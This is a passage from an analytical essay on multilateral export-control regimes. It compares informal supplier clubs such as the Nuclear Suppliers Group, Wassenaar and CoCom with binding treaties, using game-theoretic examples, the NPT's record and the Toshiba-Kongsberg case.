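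But buyers usually come back, so suppose a new contract comes up in every round, with no known end. Each country refuses to sell until it learns that the other has sold, then sells every time. A government's discount factor, δ, measures how much it cares about later rounds. It is the value today of a payment of 1 in the next round. A patient government might have a δ of 0.95, and one facing a currency crisis or a close election might have a δ of 0.5.

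If A sells now and B finds out before the next round, A gets 3 once and then −2 in every later round. The total value today is

3 − 2δ − 2δ² − 2δ³ − … = 3 − 2δ/(1 − δ)

Refusing for ever is worth 0, so A has no reason to sell if

3 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which gives 3 − 3δ ≤ 2δ, and so δ ≥ 0.6

Now suppose that B takes two rounds to find out. A collects 3 twice before restraint collapses, and the condition becomes

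3 + 3δ ≤ 2δ²/(1 − δ), which gives 3 − 3δ² ≤ 2δ², and so δ² ≥ 0.6, or δ ≥ 0.775 approximately

Two governments with a δ of 0.7 would therefore refuse every sale if they learned of each other's sales promptly, but would sell if detection took two rounds, even with the same interests and promises. Longer delays require a higher δ, at least 0.88 if detection takes four rounds and 0.95 if it takes ten.

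None of this depends on whether the promise to refuse is legally binding. Suppose that breaking a treaty brings an extra loss of reputation, which the seller suffers once the other country finds out. Let δ be 0.6 and the delay two rounds. Without the treaty, a seller makes 3 + 1.8 in the first two rounds and loses 1.8 over all the later ones, so it comes out 3 ahead. The loss of reputation arrives in the third round, when each unit is worth only 0.36 today. To cancel the gain, it would have to be at least 3 ÷ 0.36, or about 8.3, which is more than four-fifths of the value of the contract. Telling B one round earlier would also cancel the gain, without a treaty.

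The best argument for the clubs' routine notifications and consultations is that they limit the delay before other members can object to a sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group removes the delay by requiring members to consult first, whereas Wassenaar's rule allows up to 60 days. That delay hardly matters if a buyer orders one large machine every two years, but a buyer that orders components every week could stock up before anyone complained.

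Inspectors would be another source of prompt news, and the example does not count against them. They might also fill a serious gap in notifications, which rely on governments to report on themselves. A government will not send a notification if it is hiding a sale or has been fooled by a front company.

The example also depends on an odd threat, that B will punish A by selling to the weapons programme. With these figures B would do it, because −2 is better than −7, but a government that refused a sale because it feared the weapons would probably look for another way to retaliate. It might withhold its own technology from A, which a dominant supplier can do far more effectively than a small one.

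After A cheats, B's restraint also has to end for good, or at least for a long time. If B went back to refusing after one contract, A would have gained 3 and lost at most 2, so A would always do better by cheating. With a suspension of two contracts, δ has to be at least 0.82 to deter cheating. But a club that never forgives can fall apart by accident. Lipson, drawing on work by George Downs and David Rocke, notes that governments may punish a violation that never happened and start a spiral of retaliation. A licensing office could easily look like a cheat if it approved a sale in good faith to a disguised buyer.

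### What informality costs

Lipson acknowledges that the same features make an informal agreement easy to reach and easy to abandon. Governments that skip the ratification debate also never find out how much support the agreement has at home. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts*, add that informal bodies may be worse at making commitments credible and cannot carry out operations of their own. Biedermann and Stephen also note that members can easily opt out. Without leaving an export-control club, a government can interpret the rules more loosely, as the United States did when it reclassified some large drones in 2020. That change was public, but a series of generous licensing decisions would be much harder to spot.

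The theory's conditions only partly fit the clubs. In their 2011 draft, Vabulas and Snidal expect informal bodies to replace formal ones when cheating is not much of a problem, when it does little harm to others, or when governments won't accept outside scrutiny in a sensitive area. They expect informal bodies to do poorly where enforcement is the main difficulty. Export control clearly meets the scrutiny condition. But the two-supplier example is about the temptation to cheat and the harm cheating does to others, so by the other two conditions the clubs seem better suited to a stronger arrangement.

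The clubs are also less flexible than informal bodies are supposed to be. Vabulas and Snidal stress how easily such bodies can change their membership, and their best example is the G8, whose members admitted Russia and later expelled it. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia could veto its own removal, and the club has had to keep operating with a member that blocks its decisions. The advantage in speed can also be modest. The nuclear suppliers took about four years from the first proposal for a meeting to published guidelines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by Lipson's account, took more than three years to negotiate, and it came into force in 1970, two years after it opened for signature.

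Governments may also have chosen the informal form for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Roger finds only weak evidence that informal bodies are spreading because they suit modern problems better, and gives more weight to domestic politics and power. Powerful states tend to like informal bodies because they are less constrained by them, as Biedermann and Stephen point out, and some governments may use them to block a stronger institution. The founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group fits this account quite well. France's refusal shows that an informal club was the only kind available in 1975, but not that a formal one with the same members would have done worse.

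Neither survival nor a good compliance record can settle that question. In another article in the Simmons and Steinberg collection, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states often comply with international agreements because the agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. Some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group make few of the goods on its lists, and a country with no centrifuge industry can follow the guidelines on centrifuge parts for decades without ever refusing an order.

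## The case for binding rules, permanent staff and inspectors

In January 2001 Russia shipped fuel to a nuclear reactor at Tarapur in India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group required buyers like India to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites, which India did not do (the group exempted it in 2008). According to Beck and Gahlaut, in *Creating a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, 32 of the group's 34 members agreed that the shipments were inconsistent with Russia's commitments, but they could only urge Moscow to stop.

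Some scholars conclude from cases like this that the clubs should move towards binding obligations, permanent staff with their own powers, inspections or penalties.

### Judging a member's conduct

Beck and Gahlaut of the University of Georgia pointed out in 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, that Iraq had bought most of what it needed for its weapons programmes instead of smuggling or stealing it. They wanted a single organisation to replace all four clubs. Its decisions would bind members, who would have a fixed period to write them into national law. A majority could admit a new member or identify a violation, and the countries that make an item might get extra votes on whether to control it.

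The boldest proposal would put individual sales under collective control. All members would refuse to sell to buyers on a common blacklist, such as terrorist organisations. Sales of controlled goods to a second list of sensitive buyers would need the approval of two-thirds of the members, so a government could be outvoted on its own exports.

*Restructuring the Multilateral Export Control Regime System* (Joyner 2003), a thesis from the same university, also proposes a merged organisation, but one that would judge exports after they happen. CoCom's members had to approve each other's most sensitive sales in advance, and Joyner thinks today's members disagree too much about who is dangerous for that to work. Any member could refer a suspected breach, and a majority would appoint a panel of independent experts to decide what had happened and what the rules required. The panel's finding would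 stand unless every member voted to overturn it. If the panel's finding of a breach stood, the organisation would publicly condemn the offender. Under these rules, Russia could not have blocked the verdict in the Tarapur case by itself.

Joyner would not make the rules legally binding at first. Export control is so close to national security that governments would probably reject a treaty or water it down, and Joyner would rather have a precise political commitment than a vague legal one. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the plan raises precision and delegation but leaves obligation low. Joyner hopes members will eventually trust the arrangement enough to turn it into a treaty.

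These panels are modeled on the World Trade Organization. Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. The WTO reversed that rule in 1995, but its appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, which requires consensus. Joyner's plan would also keep the consensus requirement for admitting members and amending the founding documents, so a powerful country might find a similar way to obstruct it.

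It is also hard to see how the present clubs could become such a body, because any member can block a proposal to end the veto. Joyner suggests that a few influential suppliers should found a new body and count on others joining to protect their trade and reputation. Beck and Gahlaut would keep the old clubs running until the new organisation was clearly better. More than twenty years after these proposals, the four clubs are still separate.

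A fully binding treaty has an advantage over reputation or a panel because leaving it is conspicuous, whereas a club member can loosen its licensing quietly. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a government that regrets inheriting the Non-Proliferation Treaty from its predecessors may stay in anyway, because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans to countries that could impose sanctions or attack. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first fifty years.

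### Records and inspections

Permanent staff would help with the paperwork, which governments often don't do. Beck and Gahlaut cite a 2002 report by the US Congress's auditors, who found that many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had never told the others about a refusal. The United States itself had not reported any of its 27 refusals to export Australia Group items between 1996 and 2001. In the two-supplier example, cooperation failed when news of a sale travelled too slowly, whereas here some governments did not share the news at all.

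A secretariat could request missing reports and compare the ones it had. If five governments each licensed a modest order of vacuum pumps placed by a different trading company, no single order would look suspicious, but a clerk with all five licences might notice that the pumps were going to the same warehouse. This would require governments to share approvals as well as refusals, as Beck and Gahlaut recommend. Exporters would dislike having their customer lists shared, and governments might hesitate to send them to an office that also serves their rivals.

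The missile regime has had problems because it lacks such an office. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, report that knowledge and momentum can be lost each time the chair rotates, and that members have sometimes had to lobby at the last minute for someone to take the job. Countries outside the regime may also distrust it because its only permanent contact point is the French government.

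Inspectors can learn things that a supplier would never learn from a licence application. When the IAEA first inspected North Korea under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium, a bomb material, more often than it had declared. Exporters' files could not have shown this, since North Korea had built the reactor itself.

Inspectors can also miss a great deal. They visited Iraq regularly before 1991 but did not discover its secret programme, because they were checking the sites and material that Iraq had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Governments that accept it also report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment, so the agency can check a seller's account against the buyer's.

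### Two treaties and the clubs beside them

Nuclear and chemical weapons are each covered by a treaty with inspectors and by an informal club. In *Limiting the Proliferation of WMD Means of Delivery*, Renaud Chatelus, a former IAEA trade analyst, calls the nuclear treaty and club "two legs" of one system.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 |
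| Who gives up the weapons | All parties except five recognised nuclear powers | All parties |
| Inspectors | IAEA | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Club | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group |
| What the club adds | Dual-use controls, common licensing conditions, shared refusals | Controls on equipment and further chemicals, shared refusals |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts duties on buyers, which a suppliers' club cannot do. A country that joins without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and lets the IAEA account for its nuclear material, wherever that material came from. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls machine tools and other dual-use goods that the treaty's export rule does not cover. Its members can also refuse to supply a treaty party if they do not believe its explanation for a purchase, and they can restrict trade with India, Pakistan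 and Israel, which never joined the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what supporters of hardening the clubs have in mind. The United States and Russia destroyed the two largest declared stocks under inspection. Inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. The treaty also bars sellers from sending the most dangerous chemicals to countries outside it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has penalties. In April 2021 its parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Russia's vote against the suspension could not stop it, whereas in the Wassenaar Arrangement a single Russian objection would have blocked a similar measure. However, Syria was already a party to the treaty when it used the weapons, having joined in 2013.

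The Australia Group continued after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, and there were good reasons to keep it. The convention's lists cover only chemicals, while the group also controls equipment such as reaction vessels, pumps and valves. Hydrogen fluoride, which can be used to make both refrigerants and the nerve agent sarin, is on the group's list but not the convention's. The group also covers biological weapons, and the treaty banning those has no inspectors.

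Beck and Gahlaut report that some American and European officials considered the Australia Group the most effective club because Russia was not in it. Russia is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has to include difficult countries so that inspectors can visit them. A club's members can agree more easily on which exports to refuse when those countries are absent, so one organisation would struggle to do both jobs.

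Treaties that include buyers also tend to promise them technical help or freer trade. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bars its parties from keeping trade restrictions among themselves that conflict with the treaty and hamper peaceful chemistry. Some governments have used that clause to argue that the Australia Group should not exist. A missile or chip treaty open to buyers would probably contain a similar promise, which a country could cite whenever a supplier refused it a licence.

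Changing a treaty list can also take much longer. Negotiators wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists in the early 1990s, and its parties first changed them in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents a year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. Wassenaar revises its lists every year. The treaty's legal form doesn't fully explain the delay, because the convention has a simplified procedure for such changes and its parties moved fairly quickly once they had a reason. Still, a list that is updated only after an attack would work badly for electronics, which change quickly.

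### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduce proliferation?

According to CSIS, no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards. This is weaker evidence for binding rules than it seems, because governments chose whether to join, and many of those that did may never have wanted a bomb.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and half of those 20 start a programme whether or not they have joined the treaty, so the treaty has no effect. The other 80 all join, along with 4 of the 20.

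| | Countries | Start a programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the treaty | 84 | 2 | about 2% |
| Outside the treaty | 16 | 8 | 50% |

Among countries that want weapons, half start a programme whether they are inside the treaty (2 of 4) or outside it (8 of 16), so the treaty has no effect. Comparing the two rows without separating out these countries would wrongly suggest that it had prevented dozens of weapons programmes. Separating them is hard because governments don't announce whether they want weapons.

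In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this by estimating how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, based on its observable characteristics. They then matched country-years with similar characteristics where one country had joined and the other had not, and ran a regression on the matched sample. The estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside, almost a sixfold difference.

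CSIS regards this as the most credible statistical answer so far. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Records of secret programmes are poor and there are few cases, so recoding a handful of cases can change a result.

Matching also accounts only for factors researchers can observe. The estimate exaggerates the treaty's effect if governments with hidden ambitions tended to stay outside, and understates it if they tended to join for cover. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. CSIS accepts that but still doubts that statistics can settle the question, because nobody can assign treaty membership at random.

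A later study, presented by the Rising Powers Initiative, treats proliferation as reversible. It finds that the wider non-proliferation regime discourages countries without a nuclear programme from starting one, but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. One possible reason is that a government that continues its programme despite the treaty is unusually determined.

A treaty may be useful to suppliers even if it doesn't change what any government wants. Kaplow (2015) argues that several agreements can reveal what governments want, because each one screens out some governments that are unwilling to join. An export official can then treat a buyer's refusal to accept inspections as a warning. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's safeguards condition already works partly this way.

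So the treaty probably helped, and by a good deal if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right. But their study is about countries that promised not to build weapons. A treaty to replace the clubs would mostly be meant to get countries to keep their promises not to sell components, and the study does not test whether they keep those promises better when they are legally binding.

### Haves and have-nots

Many governments outside the clubs regard them as cartels, in which countries that already have a technology agree to keep it from everyone else. The missile regime is easy to criticise on these grounds because, as Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* explains, its restrictions did not originally apply to sales among members. The United States could therefore supply Britain with Trident missiles while both countries worked to deny much less capable ones to others. India officially justified making critical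 components and technologies itself by citing "embargoes/denial regimes". On this account, such resentment helped to keep some missile programmes going.

The nuclear example gives little support to the argument, made by supporters of a treaty, that buyers would accept rules they had helped to write. Argentina called the Non-Proliferation Treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to Arms Control Today's *The NPT at 50*, because it let five countries keep their weapons. The European Leadership Network (2024) argues that the main nuclear, chemical and biological treaties all reflect the influence of the five nuclear powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention is less open to this criticism than the others because its ban applies to everyone. Acceptance seems to depend on whether powerful countries give something up, which they can refuse to do in a treaty as easily as in a club.

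Some members of the missile regime tried a softer approach in 2002 with the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement under which governments declare their missile policies and give notice of launches. It was open to all countries, and 93 signed immediately. China, India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria did not, although India joined in 2016. Chatelus concludes that lowering the demands led to neither very broad membership nor progress towards stricter rules, since countries outside still saw the code as a tool of the countries that already had missiles.

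In *Beyond the MTCR* (2003), the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry instead recommends five additions to the existing arrangements: help with space launches, regional missile-free zones, a worldwide ban on intermediate-range missiles, a ban on flight tests, and verification. Graham and Mistry (2006), in *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation*, work out the two bans in more detail. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the first ban would extend that treaty to all countries. The second would stop countries from testing new missiles.

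Banning flight tests makes sense because they are hard to hide. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust and radar can track its path, whereas a factory can be underground. Armies are also reluctant to rely on an untested missile. France, Israel and India each conducted five to twelve tests before declaring a missile operational. North Korea, however, deployed its Nodong missile after a single test, so a ban would do less to stop simple designs built from proven technology.

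A country could still test a missile by calling it a satellite launcher. Graham and Mistry would therefore offer cheap launches to countries that gave up building their own rockets. The existing space powers would donate perhaps five to eight launches a year. This would give buyers a reason to join, which no export-control club gives the countries outside it.

Graham and Mistry admit that China, India, Israel and Pakistan, which had many of the missiles the intermediate-range ban was meant to remove, might not sign it at first. Graham and Mistry wanted to build on the 1987 treaty, which was legally binding and provided for on-site inspections until 2001. That treaty came ten years after the West German chancellor first raised the problem, and it collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

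Russia called for talks on a binding global missile treaty in October 2021, when it became chair of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Alberque and Wright, writing two months later, found no enthusiasm among the other members. They outlined their own treaty, with a secretariat in Vienna and UN penalties, but expected such plans to be useful mainly as a shock that makes smaller reforms possible.

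The clubs have won over some of their critics without a treaty. Argentina joined the missile regime in 1993, two years before it accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty it had once denounced, and Brazil and South Africa joined the regime in 1995. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* notes that India now belongs to three of the four clubs. Karp judged in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012) that the missile regime had "overcome uncertainty and hostility". These countries had their own reasons for joining, including changes of government and access to technology, and their admission did nothing for the countries still outside.

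Wider membership also makes agreement harder. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) considered the four clubs unable to manage current security problems and called for an additional club of "techno-democracies". Such a club would agree on controls more easily but would look even more like a cartel.

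## The case that supplier power matters more than legal form

Some researchers doubt that the choice between a club and a treaty matters much. They argue that suppliers restrict their exports when the few countries that dominate a technology agree to control it and can make other suppliers comply. Their evidence comes mainly from the nuclear trade and from CoCom, the Cold War committee that had no treaty but let each member veto the others' exports.

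### Suppliers, buyers and thwarters

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) starts from how countries sell nuclear technology. Suppliers compete for market share, and each knows the buyer can go elsewhere. Competition lowers prices, improves the product and loosens the conditions on its use. A buyer that plays four of ten possible suppliers against each other has 210 combinations to choose from. Even a buyer that negotiates with only one supplier benefits, because that supplier worries about losing the sale to another.

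Some buyers want nuclear weapons, and others, which Gheorghe calls "hedgers", want to be able to build them at short notice. The great powers that try to prevent dangerous sales to both are the "thwarters". Their best tool is a cartel whose members refuse to sell plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and insist on inspection of whatever else they sell. Great powers can also threaten sanctions, an attack or the end of an alliance, but Gheorghe expects these threats to fail if a supplier is still willing to sell.

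A single great power can put pressure on every supplier without needing a rival's agreement. Two hostile great powers undermine each other, though each can police its own camp. Several rival great powers find it hardest to agree, and a supplier that breaks the rules can hope they will quarrel over the punishment.

| Great powers | Rivalry | Expected control of suppliers | Expected spread of weapons | Matching period | New nuclear states |
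|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise | None | – |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–74 | 7 |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise | None | – |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–90 | 2 |
| One | None | Very strong | Levels off | 1991–2014 | 1 gained, 1 lost |

In the last period, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up, so the number of nuclear-armed states did not change. Gheorghe also used documents from twenty archives to trace who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after the Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, and the few later sales came with strict inspection.

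### India, South Korea and Romania

India sought nuclear technology from several countries while the superpowers were still competing to supply it. France offered it a reactor in 1951, and Indian officials let the other Western suppliers know enough about the talks to worry them. In 1955 Britain provided the design for a better reactor and gave India more control over it. That July Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to build a reactor near Bombay. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology. India had refused international inspection of its imported plants.

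South Korea started later, after President Nixon told America's allies in 1969 to do more for their own defence. Its government began looking for a way to build a bomb if it needed one, and approached Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. The United States persuaded France to withdraw, though France insisted on being compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold South Korea. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

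Romania negotiated with at least five Western countries for power reactors. When the head of Canada's state reactor company saw the terms Canada was offering, he asked, "Are we that desperate?" Canada won the contract. In 1978 Romania bought "hot cells", shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel, from a French firm that charged less than its American competitor and accepted looser inspection. Romania then stopped buying nuclear technology from the West because it feared that suppliers would demand inspection of all its nuclear sites. It gave up its military ambitions after 1989.

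South Korea's case is the best evidence for the power of suppliers, but it is less informative about the club. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had only just begun meeting, and the decisive threats came directly from the United States and Canada. Romania bought its hot cells from a member of the club in the same year that the IAEA published the club's guidelines. Its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in December 1989, before the period in which Gheorghe expects American dominance to have its full effect, and a new government might have dropped his nuclear plans anyway.

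### What ten countries can show

Ten new nuclear states in seventy years is a very small sample. If the chance of a new one appearing had been the same every year from 1945 to 2014, each of the ten would have had a 30 in 70 chance of appearing in the first 30 years, and seven or more would have done so about 8 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely but not absurd explanation for the early concentration.

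The result also depends on when researchers count India as a nuclear state. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and some scholars don't count it from that date. If India belongs in a later period, the first period has six cases, and a constant rate would produce six or more about 22 per cent of the time.

Including the United States is also odd, because it built the first bomb when there was no nuclear market. Neither it nor Britain is on Gheorghe's list of countries whose weapons programmes the market helped. Without them the counts are five, two and one, which works out to one new nuclear state every six years before 1975, one every eight years up to 1990 and one in the next 24 years. On these figures, the spread of nuclear weapons slowed only slightly in the first fifteen years of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

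The Non-Proliferation Treaty also took effect between the periods, and demand for nuclear power weakened, partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Gheorghe counts twelve countries that were seeking weapons or hedging in the late 1970s, and only one, Saudi Arabia, in 2014. The club may have made the others give up, or they may have stopped wanting weapons for reasons of their own.

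The theory also puts too much weight on relations between the great powers. Gheorghe treats 1975 to 1990 as a time of mild rivalry, although the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. According to the National Academies, the United States then persuaded its CoCom partners to allow no exceptions for exports of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union. Yet the two superpowers kept cooperating in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. That shared interest seems to have mattered more than their overall relations.

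In 2001, when the United States had no rival, Russia sent reactor fuel to India over the objections of nearly every other member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gheorghe describes a cartel in which a single objection stops a sale. CoCom worked that way, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group never has.

### CoCom's veto

The United States, Britain and France conceived the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), it probably never had a written founding agreement. Members promised to follow unanimously agreed rules but had no legal duty to do so. CoCom eventually grew to 17 members, the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

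CoCom kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country had to ask for an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week, and one objection was enough to block a sale. A government could override the committee by invoking its national interest, but a State Department official estimated that this had happened only about twelve times in thirty years.

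Most requests to CoCom succeeded. In 1977 it considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those. The low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because governments often settled awkward cases privately or never submitted them. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes a case from the 1970s in which CoCom stopped an American company from selling metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, although French firms had already sold the Soviets similar machines without asking CoCom.

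American aid helped start CoCom. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. In 1951 Congress passed a law to cut off aid to uncooperative allies, but it let the president exempt a country if a cut-off would damage American security, and no president ever cut off aid under it.

Scholars disagree about whether the American threat to withhold aid worked. Michael Lipson's *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (1999) describes the dispute. Lisa Martin argued that the United States held CoCom together by linking aid to compliance. Michael Mastanduno replied that the Europeans never believed the threat, because Washington wanted their economies to recover more than it wanted the embargo. In his account, the Korean War did more by persuading the allies that the danger was real.

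The later history fits Mastanduno's argument better. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid, yet CoCom lasted another 39 years. Officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo told the Office of Technology Assessment that they still found it useful. Japan, for example, could point to the list when it wanted to refuse a Chinese request. West German officials thought a formal CoCom would probably collapse, because parliaments would have to debate the embargo in public and France would not acknowledge it. That supports the case for informality as much as the case for supplier power.

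How much the embargo achieved is uncertain. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023) credits export controls with a critical role in the West's victory, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* also judges that CoCom worked. But *The Wall Still Stands!* (Corr, 2003) quotes a CIA study that found the Soviet Union collecting thousands of pieces of Western equipment a year, by legal and illegal means. More than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited in the early 1980s. Still, the Soviets would hardly have built such a large smuggling operation if they could have just bought the goods.

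### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for making submarine propellers. An American spy ring told the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their noise. Soviet buyers then looked for machines that could cut smoother propellers, and in 1981 they signed contracts with Toshiba Machine in Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company.

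CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once. Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis machines for a total of $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg supplied the computers that guided them. Both companies told their governments that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian site in Leningrad. The sale as described needed no exception, so CoCom's members had no opportunity to veto it. Toshiba Machine then sold four more machines for making propellers, with five axes each, by describing them as drilling equipment.

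It is not clear how the West found out. In one account, an employee of the small trading firm that had arranged the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and, when nobody paid, wrote to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and worked out the rest. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be of much use. Wrubel notes that Soviet engineers were also making progress on their own.

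The case became public in April 1987. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five. The chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation, Toshiba Machine's parent company, resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm, prosecuted its manager and drafted a new export law. Even so, The Christian Science Monitor's *Toshiba affair exposes flaw* reported that an American source was still dissatisfied with Japan, where the ministry that enforced the controls was also responsible for promoting trade.

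Congress wanted to punish the companies itself. The White House opposed the bills in a September 1987 statement, now in the Reagan Library, arguing that the real problem was weak national controls, which allied governments had to fix. The following year, Congress passed an act that banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period, with some exceptions. As Corr points out, the companies had broken no American law and used no American technology. The act also required similar penalties for future serious breaches of CoCom's rules. Those rules still did not bind governments, but a foreign firm that broke them now risked losing the American market.

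### Why CoCom's successor was weaker

With the Soviet Union gone, CoCom's members decided in November 1993 to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. The United States had come to think the embargo was holding back economic reform in Russia, and several allies resented American dominance of the committee.

The Wassenaar Arrangement took more than two years to negotiate. The Americans wanted to keep Russia out until it gave up existing contracts to sell submarines, tanks and aircraft to Iran. The Europeans thought that a new arrangement without Russia would be pointless, and Washington gave way in June 1995. The first full meeting, in April 1996, broke down over when a member had to report a sale that another member had refused to make. The choice was between reporting when the licence was issued and reporting only after the sale was complete. In July, Russia agreed to report when the licence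 was issued, and the arrangement could begin.

Michael Lipson suggests that the Wassenaar Arrangement's members left out a veto to avoid deadlock in a body nearly twice the size of CoCom. They no longer agreed on whom they were arming against, and several of them had been CoCom's targets. The United States could not force the others to accept a veto, because a trade war would have hurt Americans too, and its richer allies knew it. According to Corr, the United States later asked for a no-undercut rule and did not get it. US auditors found in 2002 that the United States was the only member worried about China acquiring chipmaking equipment.

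Neither CoCom nor Wassenaar was based on a treaty, so legal form can't explain why CoCom was so much stricter. The loss of American economic dominance is a plausible explanation, but so is the loss of a common enemy, and the two happened too close together to separate their effects. Lipson gives more weight to changing ideas about how a responsible country should behave, which brought former enemies into Wassenaar.

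### A penalty on the seller

The two-supplier example shows what power could add. With a contract worth 10 and a harm of 7, each country did better by selling, regardless of what the other did. Now suppose a powerful third country penalizes any seller.

| Penalty | A's gain from selling if B refuses | A's gain from selling if B sells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 |

With a penalty of 4, A refuses if it expects B to refuse and sells if it expects B to sell, so the two still need to reassure each other. Once the penalty is above 5, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. They don't need to trust each other, care about future contracts or sign anything. A treaty could also provide the penalty, but only if somebody enforced it.

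In 1990 Congress created a penalty of this kind for foreign firms that knowingly trade in items on the Missile Technology Control Regime's list and so help a country outside the regime build large missiles. If the items are less sensitive, the firm is denied for two years US export licences for missile goods and US government contracts related to missiles. If they are among the most sensitive, it loses all US government contracts, along with export licences for a much wider range of goods, and the president may also ban its products from the United States.

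The law, as Congress wrote it, does not apply to a sale that a member government has properly licensed, or to one where that government is already taking action against the firm. It therefore deters outsiders and smugglers, but not members that interpret the guidelines generously.

The law's first major test came in 1992. Glavkosmos, a Russian state company, had agreed to sell India's space agency rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. Washington imposed two-year sanctions on both organizations. In July 1993 Russia agreed to deliver the engines without the manufacturing technology, and it later joined the regime. The United States had also offered Russia joint space projects and a share of the commercial satellite launch market, so the sanctions were only part of Russia's reason to agree.

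The threat is weaker if sellers doubt that it will last. In 1991 the United States penalised two Chinese firms over missile technology for Pakistan, then lifted the sanctions in 1992 when China promised to follow the regime's guidelines. It imposed new sanctions in 1993, again over Pakistan, and lifted them in 1994 after another promise. In the example, a seller that expects to escape the penalty half the time will be deterred only if the penalty is above 10, the full value of the contract.

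Delay also weakens the threat of punishment. Congress punished Toshiba Machine seven years after the first contracts. If a seller cares 10 per cent less about a loss for each year of delay, a penalty seven years away has to be about 2.1 times as large as an immediate one to deter it equally.

### The cost of relying on one powerful country

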